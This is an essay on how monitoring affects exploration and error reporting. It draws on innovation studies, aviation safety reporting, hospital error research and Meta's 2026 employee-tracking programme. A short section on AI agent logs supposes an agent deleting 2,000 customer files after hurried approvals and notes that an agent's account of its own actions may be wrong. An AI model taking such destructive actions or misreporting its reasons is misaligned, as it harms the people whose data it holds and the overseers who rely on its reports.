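A flop is a paper that ranks lower in citations, among papers of the same year, than anything its author published before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues interpret the extra flops as a sign of greater risk-taking. But if total output rose by 39% and flops by 35%, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. This comparison is rough because they estimated the two increases by different methods. Changes in subject matter are more direct evidence of exploration. The institute's scientists took up newer topics, and the keywords of their later papers overlapped about 10% less with those of their earlier ones.

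Their output did not exceed the comparison group's until four or five years after the appointment, so a funder that judged them after three years would have seen no benefit from the extra freedom.

The main weakness is that the institute did not choose scientists at random, and its expert panels may have picked people who were about to try something new anyway. Weighting can correct only for differences recorded in the data. The institute's scientists also had generous budgets and may have attracted better students. They produced no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH funding.

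The study is also more informative about the consequences of observation than about observation itself. Howard Hughes scientists were still observed, because they presented their work at annual meetings and defended it before a panel of eminent researchers. They differed from NIH grantees mainly in how soon a judgement could end their funding and in whether they had to deliver a particular project.

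### A laboratory test with a lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso's *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013) avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning 379 participants to pay schemes. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price and recipe. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district. The best location was near a school, but it required a different recipe and price, so people who moved there usually had to lose money before they could earn more.

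| Pay scheme | Rounds away from the business district, first ten rounds | Participants at the best location in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profits from the last ten rounds only | 82% | 80% |
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Share of profits from all rounds | 51% | 40% |
| Last ten rounds only, with dismissal for low early profits | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with a severance payment | 59% | 65% |

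Under the first scheme, early failure didn't reduce participants' pay, and later success increased it. Adding a threat of dismissal nearly halved the share of participants who found the best location, even though they could avoid dismissal by following the old manager's advice. The severance payment seems to have partly reversed this drop, but the final-round figures leave out participants who lost their jobs (18% without the payment and 27% with it). When Ederer and Manso looked at all participants' choices just after the tenth round, the benefit of the payment was no longer statistically significant.

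The computer recorded every choice under all five schemes, so participants were equally visible in each. Differences in how early results affected their pay and their survival in the game changed their behaviour. This supports the idea that people can explore under observation if failure does not hurt them. But the stakes were small, with average earnings of $24, and the game lasted an hour. Manso also co-wrote both tests of the theory, so replications by other researchers would be valuable.

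### What review catches and privacy hides

The fixed-wage group shows a drawback of removing accountability. Exploring could not lower its members' pay, yet they spent less time on each decision (24 seconds, compared with 31 under the first scheme). Only 55% kept careful notes of their results, compared with 82%. Many admitted afterwards that they had tried to finish with as little effort as possible.

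Review can also stop bad projects early, and exploration often depends on this. In the worked example, exploring is worthwhile only because the worker drops the new method after a failure. A worker who kept using it regardless would average 0.96 successes, fewer than with the known method. People who have tied their reputation to a project may be slow to abandon it, and an outside reviewer can help. Manso finds that feedback is essential to exploration for a similar reason. A review can end a failing project without punishing the person who tried it.

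Secrecy also prevents good methods from spreading. Suppose ten colleagues would adopt the new method in the second period if they saw it succeed in the first. Together they would gain an expected 10 × 0.48 × (0.725 − 0.5) = 1.08 successes, compared with the 0.088 that the explorer gains even in secret.

In the phone factory, the same secrecy that protected good ideas also protected rule-breaking. Workers removed or cut up their protective gloves and put them back on when customers visited. Some inspectors checked two phones at once. One line's whiteboard showed exactly 240 units hour after hour because the person filling it in wrote down the target without looking at the real count. The workers insisted that none of this did harm, and the output figures did exclude defective units, but they would not reflect a fault that appears only after months of use.

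Bernstein's curtains did not remove this risk, and workers behind them kept smoothing the numbers on their whiteboards. But the factory's computers counted every good unit, so the workers could not hide a real fall in output. After about a month, analysts noticed the improvement and people went inside to see what was different. The workers had time to test their methods before they had to defend them, and managers could still learn what worked.

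Privacy is more dangerous in research because there is often no such counter. If the only evidence of a result is the researcher's own report, someone who works unobserved can make the result up. Detailed records of what researchers did help protect against this kind of fraud and help honest colleagues repeat the work.

### Logs of experiments and computing in AI research

None of these studies involved AI researchers, so applying them to AI companies is an inference. Experiments on AI models usually run on shared computers that can log who started each run, its settings, computing time and result. A failed experiment leaves as complete a record as a successful one. Managers rarely have time to read thousands of these records, but a language model could summarise them and rank researchers by how much computing they used per successful run.

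Such a ranking would give managers the information they need to impose the penalty in the worked example, which could be as mild as a smaller computing budget next quarter. Researchers would then have reason to run slight variations on methods that already work. They might also label risky experiments as routine tests, or move their first attempts to personal machines. The success rate in the logs could rise while the research became less inventive.

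It seems better to keep the logs and limit their use than to delete them, because they expose wasted computing and invented results and let colleagues learn from failures. A company could allow staff to consult the logs to check and repeat experiments, but bar managers from using individual failed runs in decisions about pay or dismissal. It could also let researchers use a small share of its computing, such as 5%, without approval, which would limit any waste to that share. Larger experiments would still need a review, as would any experiment that could harm people outside the company.

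How long to wait before judging a researcher depends on how long a method takes to show results. The Howard Hughes scientists needed four or five years to pull ahead, while the curtained lines did so within weeks. Many AI experiments produce results in hours or days, so waiting a few months might be enough for small projects but is unlikely to be enough for a new line of research.

Researchers would also have to believe that failure is acceptable, and a written policy may not convince them. Manso describes how Bank of America turned 25 branches into test sites and told the team in charge to aim for a failure rate of 30%. In the first year the rate was only 10%. The team's leader explained that they were still trying to gain acceptance within the bank and would not get it if they failed too often.

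## Error reporting in airlines and hospitals

Airlines have had longer than most employers to persuade staff that it is safe to admit a failure. Pilots also work under close monitoring. Instruments store the aircraft's height, speed and control settings, a voice recorder captures what the pilots say in the cockpit, and controllers follow the aircraft on radar. Yet people who work in American aviation send in about 100,000 voluntary reports a year, many of them about their own mistakes. Close monitoring and error reporting can evidently coexist, but it took decades of negotiation over who may see the records and how they may use them. Hospitals have borrowed parts of the arrangement, with less success.

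### Why NASA collects the reports

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Washington's Dulles airport in cloud. They descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

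The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. But the FAA also punishes pilots who break its rules, and it soon recognised that few would confess to it. *ASRS*, a NASA paper on the design of the system that resulted, explains that the FAA therefore asked NASA to act as a neutral intermediary. NASA does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying most of the cost. The promise of immunity came only after a "significant bureaucratic battle", according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

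A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, for example, can fill in a form online or on paper. The top part, called the identification strip, holds the pilot's name and contact details. Two analysts with aviation experience screen the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that others might meet, such as a misleading chart, they send an alert without names to whoever can fix it. They may also phone the pilot for details. NASA then returns the strip with a date stamp and keeps no copy. The analysts delete everything that could identify the pilot or anyone else in the report, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* adds that NASA destroys the original report. After that, nobody can obtain the name from NASA, even by court order.

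The pilot keeps the stamped strip as proof of the report. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency does not ask NASA for reports and may not use them to punish anyone. It can still learn of the mistake from another source, such as a controller, and may formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot reported to NASA within ten days, broke the rule by accident, and has no other violation on record from the previous five years. In 1999, AOPA's *Legal Briefing* reported that more than 90% of enforcement cases against pilots with a NASA report qualified for this immunity.

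The arrangement makes reporting worthwhile even for a selfish pilot. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the FAA will learn of the altitude mistake from radar, and a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000 in pay. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of $2,000. Confessing to an agency that could use the confession would raise that to $20,000. A report to NASA leaves the chance of discovery at 10% but, if the immunity applies, reduces the cost to zero. If better radar raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the report would be worth $10,000 instead of $2,000. More monitoring can therefore lead to more reporting if reporting reduces the punishment and the report cannot be used as evidence.

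The protection has limits. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to accident investigators, with the reporter's name attached, and sends the FAA a copy of both. The immunity also does not cover deliberate violations or mistakes that reveal a lack of competence. These exceptions make the system politically defensible, but they remove protection from the cases with the worst consequences, where people have the most to fear.

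### How many reports arrive

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. Annual totals were 90,100 in 2014, 107,879 in 2019 and 106,087 in 2023, and by April 2026 the system was generally receiving more than 10,000 reports a month. Airline and air taxi pilots filed more than half of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, and flight attendants filed another 1,302.

The growth probably overstates how much more willing people have become to report to NASA, because many airlines run their own schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs, and some forward copies to NASA electronically. According to FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021), 262 operators had such schemes, with separate programmes for pilots, mechanics and other groups. The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying, and can change without pilots becoming more careful or more afraid to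 report. Reports to NASA fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong. A hundred reports about one runway may mean that it is dangerous, or that the pilots who use it are conscientious. The reports are better evidence of why people make mistakes, because an analyst can ask the people involved. A radar track can show that a crew missed an altitude, for instance, but not that they were chatting. In 1981, reports to NASA contributed to a rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight.

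### Flight data and the gatekeeper

Airlines can detect some problems without a pilot's report. Under a voluntary program called Flight Operational Quality Assurance, they routinely download data from ordinary flights and search them for signs of danger. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes the process. A recorder on the aircraft stores sensor readings, sometimes for more than 2,000 variables. Maintenance staff collect the data every few days, or the aircraft transmits them after landing. Software then compares the readings with limits the airline has set, such as a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute on approach. It might flag a bank angle of 45 degrees and rate 60 degrees as more serious.

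A team that includes pilot representatives checks whether each flagged event was real. For example, a pilot who appears to have drifted off course may only have been switching to a parallel runway. The team mostly studies patterns across many flights. If every type of aircraft descends steeply at one airport, the local procedures are a more likely cause than the pilots.

The software hides the crew's identity from the team that analyses the data. Only a gatekeeper, usually a working captain chosen by the pilots' union, can link an event to a crew, and only for a limited time. If the team wants to know why a crew banked sharply, the gatekeeper has to agree before anyone contacts the crew, and is normally the one who phones them. Managers can therefore learn what happened and why without learning who was flying.

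The regulator is also bound by rules. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the regulation behind the scheme, bars the agency from using the data to punish an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines and pilots' unions had threatened to leave the voluntary programmes if there was no such rule. In return, airlines with approved programmes must send the FAA summary data and correct the problems they find. If they don't, the FAA can withdraw its approval, and any data they collect afterwards are not protected.

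That regulation does not stop an airline from disciplining its own pilots. Pilots' protection from their employer comes from the agreement between their union and the airline, and in some cases from whistleblower statutes. The FAA calls the agreement crucial for winning pilots' support, which seems to have lasted. FAA's *Supporting Statement A*, a 2026 filing, reports that 57 operators have a programme, up from 46 in 2021, and that the largest pilots' union wrote in support. The scheme is unusual among those described so far because employees could veto it and still endorse it after two decades, although a union's endorsement does not show how individual pilots feel.

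HindSight (2021), a safety magazine, reports that some airlines now let pilots compare their own flights with the average on a tablet. Experiments on office workers have rarely included this kind of developmental monitoring. But the magazine also reports that pilots' unions loathe the idea of cameras in the cockpit. Pilots have accepted the use of particular data under particular conditions, not monitoring in general.

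| | Report to NASA | Flight data programme |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the record | A person decides to report | Software detects that a reading has passed a limit |
| Who can identify the crew | NASA's staff, until they return the strip | The gatekeeper, for a limited time |
| Main strength | Can explain why a mistake happened | Catches events that nobody reported or noticed |
| Main gap | Misses whatever people keep to themselves | Misses motives, misunderstandings and anything without a sensor |
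| Not protected | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations | Criminal or deliberate acts |

### Just culture, and what happens when protection fails

Safety specialists call the principle behind these schemes a just culture. An organisation with a just culture punishes gross negligence and deliberate violations, but not honest mistakes that others with the same training might have made. A common version for hospitals, by the engineer and lawyer David Marx, adds a category in between for people who take shortcuts because they no longer notice the danger, and recommends coaching them instead of punishing them.

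The FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never breached the confidentiality of a report. Airlines' own schemes have a weaker record. After a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, victims' families sued and asked for safety reports by the airline's pilots. In 2008 a federal court ruled that no legal privilege protected the reports. That year, American Airlines' scheme for pilots lapsed for a time because the airline and the union could not agree on protection from discipline. NASA's paper had warned that fear of liability can distort what employees tell a company and what the company passes on.

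The government has since extended some protections. In October 2026, the FAA exempted information that companies share through a national safety partnership from most freedom of information requests (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The order excludes information about possible crimes, falsification, reckless conduct and substance abuse. The FAA's general rules on such information also allow it to disclose the information for a criminal investigation or prosecution (FAA, 2001). Employees thus have to trust that prosecutors will not treat an honest mistake as a crime.

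Air traffic control provides some of the few before-and-after counts of how legal changes affect reporting. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet in Amsterdam abandoned its take-off because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Dutch prosecutors charged three controllers. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker cites a controllers' representative who found that incident reports fell by half the following year.

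Denmark went the other way in 2001, when it gave controllers and pilots confidentiality and immunity for most reports. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, says that controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to 980. Part of that increase came from minor events that nobody used to report, so a better comparison is reports of aircraft coming too close together, which rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Such incidents are unlikely to have become three times as common in a year. However, the law also made it an offence not to report, so the whole increase can't be credited to immunity. Both cases lack a comparison group, but the changes are large and support the same conclusion.

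Pilots appear less open about their health than about their flying errors. They need a medical certificate to fly, and a diagnosis of depression can put it at risk. *Pilots Hide Things From Their AME and Congress Just Admitted Why* (Darragh, 2026) argues that pilots conceal problems from the aviation medical examiner because honesty could end their careers. The article is an opinion piece, not a survey, but the US Senate passed two bills to address the problem in September 2026. *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the bills aim to reduce stigma and clarify which medications pilots may take. If pilots readily admit to flying at the wrong altitude but hide a prescription, their reports to NASA depend more on the consequences of reporting than on a general habit of candour.

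### When better units record more errors

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reports that hospital units with better leadership and working relationships had higher rates of drug errors. Amy Edmondson, who began the research in the early 1990s as a doctoral student at Harvard, had expected well-led teams of nurses to make fewer errors. She surveyed staff in eight units at two hospitals about their manager and how well they worked together. Other researchers had counted each unit's drug errors by reading charts and asking staff. The rates differed about tenfold across the units.

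Edmondson suspected that the good units were more open about errors, not more careless. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey scores then interviewed staff and observed the units. The assistant's ranking of the units by openness closely matched the ranking by recorded errors. Nurses in the more open units saw mistakes as normal and talked about them with their manager, while nurses in the other units expected blame and kept mistakes to themselves. Edmondson later built on this idea in research on psychological safety, a team's belief that it is safe to speak up.

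Eight units are very few, and the more open ones may also have had sicker patients who needed more drugs. The study did not measure the true number of errors, so it cannot prove that the open units were safer. But it does show why a count of reports is a poor measure of safety. The number of recorded errors is

errors made × share that come to light

A hospital unit that makes 100 errors and records 60% of them has 60 on file. A unit that makes 150 errors and records 20% has 30 on file, so it looks twice as safe even though it makes 50% more errors. If a new monitoring system frightened the first unit's staff into recording only 30% of errors, the unit's recorded errors would fall by half, but patients would be no safer.

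Organisations tend to interpret changes in the number of safety reports favourably, whether the number rises or falls. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* recorded 2,079 reports from charter airlines in 2025, fewer than the year before, and described the decline as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, though the foundation plans to check whether people have grown tired of reporting. The Swiss aviation regulator, FOCA, received 14,972 reports in the same year and attributes the rise since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture. Both explanations may be right, but an organisation that credits safety when reports fall and culture when they rise cannot learn of a problem from the number of reports.

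One way to tell whether fewer error reports mean fewer errors or just less reporting is to measure errors by a second method. *Patient safety in the operating room* (van Beuzekom, Boer and colleagues, 2012) did this at two Dutch university hospitals. One hospital standardised its equipment, trained its operating staff and introduced an electronic reporting system, and the other changed nothing. The study counted reports and also surveyed staff anonymously about how often errors, near misses and accidents happened in their department. After the programme, staff in the first hospital perceived fewer incidents than those in the second, and reports in the relevant categories fell too. If people had merely stopped reporting, the perceived rate should have stayed the same. The test is imperfect, since staff who have heard a lot about a safety programme may think things have improved even if they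 haven't, but it requires little more than a questionnaire.

### Correcting a colleague in time

When a patient has just received the wrong drug, someone in the room has to speak up, because a report filed later cannot help that patient. Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014), in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, reviewed 26 studies and found that staff often hesitate even when they recognise a danger. They fear reprisals, conflict and looking incompetent, and some expect that nobody will act on what they say. The attitude of the senior person present strongly influences whether they speak up. Only a few of the studies linked speaking up to what happened to patients, so the review is better evidence of why staff stay silent than of the harm their silence does.

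In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, Schwappach and Gehring (2014) studied which circumstances keep people from speaking up. They gave 1,013 Swiss nurses, doctors and other cancer-care staff four short descriptions of a colleague's error. Each description came in eight versions, varying details such as the colleague's rank or the number of people watching. Participants rated perceived harm and discomfort on scales from 1 to 7.

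| Colleague's error | Perceived harm to the patient | Discomfort about speaking up | Would speak up | Range across the eight versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a safety rule when preparing medication | 5.79 | 2.39 | 90% | 82–94% |
| Fails to check a prescription properly | 5.67 | 3.16 | 89% | 74–96% |
| Breaks a safety rule in a lumbar puncture | 5.60 | 3.18 | 79% | 59–92% |
| Forgets to disinfect their hands | 5.68 | 3.85 | 68% | 45–81% |

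Embarrassment probably explains why staff were so much less willing to mention unwashed hands than the other three errors, since they thought all four were about equally dangerous. They were least willing when the offender was a senior doctor. They were also less likely to challenge a senior doctor over a prescription when several colleagues were present. Staff without management duties found speaking up more uncomfortable than managers did, even though both groups rated the danger the same.

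The cases were hypothetical, and people tend to say they would act more bravely than they do, so the overall figure of 81% is probably too high. The differences between versions are more trustworthy, because the researchers assigned the versions at random and each person had the same reason to exaggerate.

If a nurse hesitates to correct a surgeon in front of three colleagues, a camera that preserves the correction for managers or lawyers might make the nurse more hesitant, or less so if the nurse expects the recording to show that the correction was right. The Swiss study did not include a camera, so its results can't show which would happen.

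### Cameras in the operating room

Supporters of recording can reply, with good reason, that people fail to report most errors anyway. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared patients' records with hospitals' incident reports and found that staff had not reported 86% of the events in which care had harmed a patient. Often staff did not think of the event as something to report, so fear was not the only reason. Recordings might reveal those events, which better protection for people who report errors would not do.

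The best-known recorder for surgery is the OR Black Box, which the surgeon Teodor Grantcharov developed in Toronto. It combines video of the room and the operation with sound and readings from the patient's monitors. Jung, Grantcharov and colleagues analysed recordings of 132 keyhole operations in *First-Year Analysis of the Operating Room Black Box Study* (2020). Reviewers counted a median of 20 technical errors and 138 distracting noises, such as alarms and doors, per operation. Most of the errors were small, and a surgeon would not file an incident report for each one. But surgeons can learn from small errors before one becomes serious, much as airlines learn from flight data.

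Video can also change behaviour. In an intensive care unit in New York State, Armellino and colleagues (2012) had outside auditors watch cameras aimed at the sinks and hand-gel dispensers. Staff cleaned their hands on 6.5% of the occasions when they should have, and this rose to 81.6% after the unit began to display the results on boards in the corridor. The change counts as deterrence rather than a chilling effect. Missed hand cleaning was the lapse that the Swiss staff were least willing to point out to each other, so without the cameras, colleagues would probably have said nothing about it.

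Neither study measured whether staff reported fewer mistakes or spoke less freely once the cameras were running. Some staff appear to resent the cameras. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2024 that people at one hospital had turned the black box's cameras around or unplugged them, and that some surgeons refused to work in the rooms that had them. The system blurs faces and alters voices, but anyone with the day's operating list could work out who was there. Flight data programmes solve that problem with a gatekeeper. A hospital that wants the benefits of recording without discouraging staff from speaking up or reporting mistakes would probably need a similar arrangement, along with a written rule on whether managers may use a recording to discipline staff.

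### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, had to give a sedative called Versed to a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey. Vaught could not find it in the electronic dispensing cabinet, which listed the drug under its generic name. She used the cabinet's override function, typed "VE" and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. After Vaught gave her the drug, Murphey stopped breathing, and she died the next day.

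Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as colleagues discovered it. The hospital dismissed Vaught and reached a settlement with the family, but did not report the error to regulators as it should have. The regulators learned of it from an anonymous tip in 2018. Prosecutors charged Vaught in 2019 and relied on Vaught's admissions and the cabinet's records of the override. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The sentence was three years' probation.

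The case is hard to classify even within a just culture. Prosecutors argued that Vaught was reckless because she had ignored several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial, and because vecuronium is a powder whereas Versed is a liquid. The defence answered that using the override was a shortcut that had become normal, since nurses at the hospital routinely used it at the time because of problems with a new computer system. The jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide, so it did not fully accept the prosecutors' view. Aviation's rules would not have protected her much, since NASA's promise of confidentiality does not cover fatal accidents.

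Nursing and patient safety organisations warned that the conviction would discourage nurses from reporting errors. This prediction is plausible, given what happened to Dutch controllers' reports, but testing it would require report counts from many hospitals before and after March 2022 and an independent measure of how many errors occurred. Researchers would also have to allow for the pandemic, which had exhausted nurses and driven many out of the profession. A survey in which nurses say they would now report less is weaker evidence, for the same reason as the Swiss vignettes.

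In 2024, without waiting for such evidence, Kentucky legislators gave health workers immunity from criminal charges over mistakes in care, with exceptions that include gross negligence. A prosecutor could still argue that a case like Vaught's was gross negligence, so a nurse deciding whether to report a mistake still faces the legal uncertainty that Schauer described.

### Logs of what AI agents do

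AI agents are programs that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. A company that uses them can record their actions more completely than an airline records a flight. A log can contain every command, every file the agent opened and every message it sent, which helps investigators reconstruct incidents like those OpenAI has published about its own agents. These logs have the same gap as flight data and the dispensing cabinet's records. The table gives a hypothetical example in which an agent deletes the wrong files.

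| What the log contains | What a person might have to add |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted 2,000 customer files at 14:06 | The team had forgotten to tell it that there was no other copy |
| An engineer approved the deletion within two seconds | The agent asks for approval 300 times a day, so everyone clicks without reading |
| The agent had permission to delete files | A manager had lifted the usual restriction to meet a deadline |
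| Nothing | A colleague had spotted the same danger a week earlier and changed the plan before starting the agent |

An agent can also explain why it acted, but the explanation may be wrong, and it has no access to what the staff thought or said to each other in the corridor. The last row describes a near miss, like that of the United flight before the TWA crash. It leaves no trace unless the colleague decides to mention it.

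But the log does identify the engineer who clicked within two seconds. If the company disciplines that engineer, the next one has a reason to wait ten seconds before clicking, still without reading, and to say nothing about the 300 requests. An airline would instead look first at how quickly everyone approves such requests. If it needed to know more, a gatekeeper chosen by the staff would ask the engineer in confidence, unless there were signs of a deliberate act.

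Keeping reports anonymous would be harder in a small AI team than in an airline. An airline with thousands of pilots can publish the number of steep descents at an airport without identifying any of them. If only four engineers use an agent, their manager may be able to work out who made a mistake even from a summary without names. A company could combine the figures of several teams or have an outside body collect the reports, as the FAA did with NASA.

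## Meta's recording of its employees' computer use

Companies that want AI agents to do office work need recordings of people doing it, and few exist. In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told employees in the United States that it was installing software on their work computers to make such recordings, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software would record keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements in work-related apps and websites, and take occasional snapshots of the screen. RTÉ reports that it would cover hundreds of websites, including Google, Wikipedia, GitHub and Slack. The software could therefore capture searches and messages to colleagues as well as routine clicks.

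### Meta's purpose and promises

Meta told staff that its models struggled with simple operations such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. In a separate memo, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, described a larger aim, in which agents would "primarily do the work" while employees directed and reviewed them and helped them improve. Meta wanted the recordings to improve its models, so the monitoring was neither evaluative nor developmental.

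Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said that the company would use the data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance. Stone also said that safeguards protected "sensitive content", but did not say which content the software would leave out. Turner reports in *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool* that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a staff meeting in May that no humans were reviewing the data and that Meta stripped out content as far as possible. Zuckerberg said that the models had to learn from "really smart people", and he considered Meta's staff more intelligent on average than the contractors it could hire instead.

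### What employees objected to

Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* takes its title from the most popular comment under the announcement, in which an employee asked how to opt out. Bosworth replied that nobody could opt out on a work laptop. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports other replies from Bosworth. When staff asked how Meta would avoid recording details of their health and finances, since the software could monitor their use of Gmail, he suggested that they might prefer not to check personal email on a work computer. When asked what kind of privacy review the project had gone through, he answered "the usual kind?"

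Employees also worried that the software would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some complained that it drained laptop batteries and increased their home internet usage. Many also feared they were training their replacements. Meta was about to lay off 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 people. Engadget's *Meta employees are protesting the company's mouse tracking program* quotes an employee who called the programme "incredibly demoralizing" and another who accused Bosworth of callousness.

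Better filters could keep passwords out of the data, and a credible limit on how Meta used the data could reassure employees who feared discipline. Neither would ease their fear of being replaced, because Meta openly intended its agents to take over most of the work.

### From the petition to the suspension

On 12 May, eight days before the layoffs, employees left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on toilet paper dispensers at several American offices. According to The Jerusalem Post, they used the flyers to call Meta the "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and ask colleagues to sign an online petition against the software. Both cited the National Labor Relations Act, an American law that protects workers who organise to improve their conditions.

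The petition had more than 1,500 signatures by the time Meta made concessions, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*. In a memo of 2 June, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta's AI division, announced that staff could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions. heise online's *After protests* lists the grounds for an exemption: handling sensitive content, limited bandwidth at home and limited access to power during field work. It also reports that the software would summarise activity instead of recording the exact words people typed, and that only a few engineers could see the raw data.

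Meta's executives gave different reasons for scaling back the tracking. Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*, quotes Kasriel's memo, which acknowledged worries about personal data, battery life and control. The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* reports a technical reason that Bosworth gave in an interview filmed in late June. He said that varied data mattered more for the models than a large volume of it, so Meta could do without people who did not want to take part. Bosworth also said that Meta had added an "infinite pause" a couple of weeks after the launch, whereas the memo, sent six weeks after the launch, offered pauses of half an hour at a time. The protest probably contributed to the change, but it may have won concessions that required Meta to give up little.

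On 22 June Meta suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open data the software had collected. According to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026), the data included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed them. Bosworth said that a researcher had put a processed version of the data in the wrong place, and that Meta did not suspect foul play. An airline's safety team would also ask how one researcher's mistake could expose such records to the entire staff.

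| What Meta had said | What emerged later |
|---|---|
| It would keep the data "tightly controlled" | The entire staff could have read some of it |
| It stripped out content as far as possible | Private conversations and transcriptions were among the exposed data |
| It would use the data only to train models | It has not explained how it used them, or whether it trained a model on them |

The first assurance comes from Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026). The last row shows only that employees could not check whether Meta kept its promise, not that Meta broke it.

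In mid-September the programme was still on hold. The petition had more than 1,800 signatures by then, and its organisers wanted Meta to cancel the programme permanently. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that participation would be optional if Meta brought the programme back.

### Whether training data could serve discipline

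No published evidence shows that Meta used the recordings to discipline anyone or to find the source of a leak. It would have had reason to try, because employees passed internal memos and screenshots to several news organisations while the software was running. An investigator with access to the recordings could have looked for people who had a particular memo open shortly before a reporter received it.

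Raw keystrokes also contain things that people decided not to say. If an employee types "we knew this would fail", deletes it, and sends "the test may merit another look", a keystroke log can hold the deleted sentence, which an archive of messages would not. The log would thus expose people who had censored themselves to stay out of trouble. Summaries reduce this danger only if the company discards the original keystrokes. Meta said that a few engineers could see raw data, which implies that it kept at least some.

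The pause button gives incomplete protection, because a pause leaves a gap in the recording. If an employee pauses at two o'clock to book a doctor's appointment and a newspaper publishes an internal memo at four, the gap may look suspicious. The button protects each employee better if many people press it for ordinary reasons.

However, ending the programme would not make a leaker safe. A source told Business Insider, according to Entrepreneur, that Meta had already monitored its work computers in some form for years. The new software made this monitoring more detailed, but staff who feared an investigation already had some reason to be careful before April.

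The credibility of Meta's promise to employees depends on who could enforce it. Spokespeople and executives made the promise, and later executives could withdraw it. The programme did not run in Europe, where, as Platformer notes, privacy law and worker protections hinder such tracking. The United States has no comparable federal restrictions, according to heise online, although some states require employers to tell staff about monitoring. Meta's employees also had neither a union agreement nor a gatekeeper like those that protect American pilots.

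A company can also break such a promise without choosing to. A manager who came across a private conversation in the exposed data could not easily forget it when deciding whom to promote. A court can order a company to produce records, as happened with Comair's safety reports. Deleting the raw recordings soon after training would protect employees better than a rule about their use, because nobody could search them afterward. Meta would be unable to train later models on them, and employees would still need an outside auditor, or someone they had chosen themselves, to confirm the deletion.

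This matters particularly to people who organise protests. *Who's Got the Power* (2026), a white paper from the American privacy organisation EPIC, uses the term "algorithmic unionbusting" for the use of workplace technology to identify, coerce or oust organisers, and acknowledges that the practice can be hard to recognise. Meta's software covered Slack, so it could have recorded employees discussing the petition there, though that does not mean anyone at Meta looked at such discussions.

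### Who could afford to sign

The petition is clear evidence that monitoring can provoke dissent. Some students in the theme park experiments also criticised their AI monitor, but they had no jobs at risk. At Meta, more than 1,500 people signed the petition even though senior executives had already refused its demand.

Employees had grievances besides monitoring. In *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, Bansal (2026) interviewed a Meta employee in London who was organising a union. The organiser said colleagues had long accepted some risk of a layoff in return for high pay, but not when combined with "invasive monitoring" and a lack of respect. Meta had also moved thousands of people into AI teams against their will. One of them asked in an internal chat whether they could swap places with someone being laid off.

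That message, even if partly a joke, suggests why layoffs can make people bolder. Employees who expect to lose their jobs anyway, or no longer much want them, have less reason to fear punishment. But layoffs also make it easier for a vengeful manager to remove critics, because a petition signer who was one of 8,000 employees dismissed would find it hard to prove that signing was the reason.

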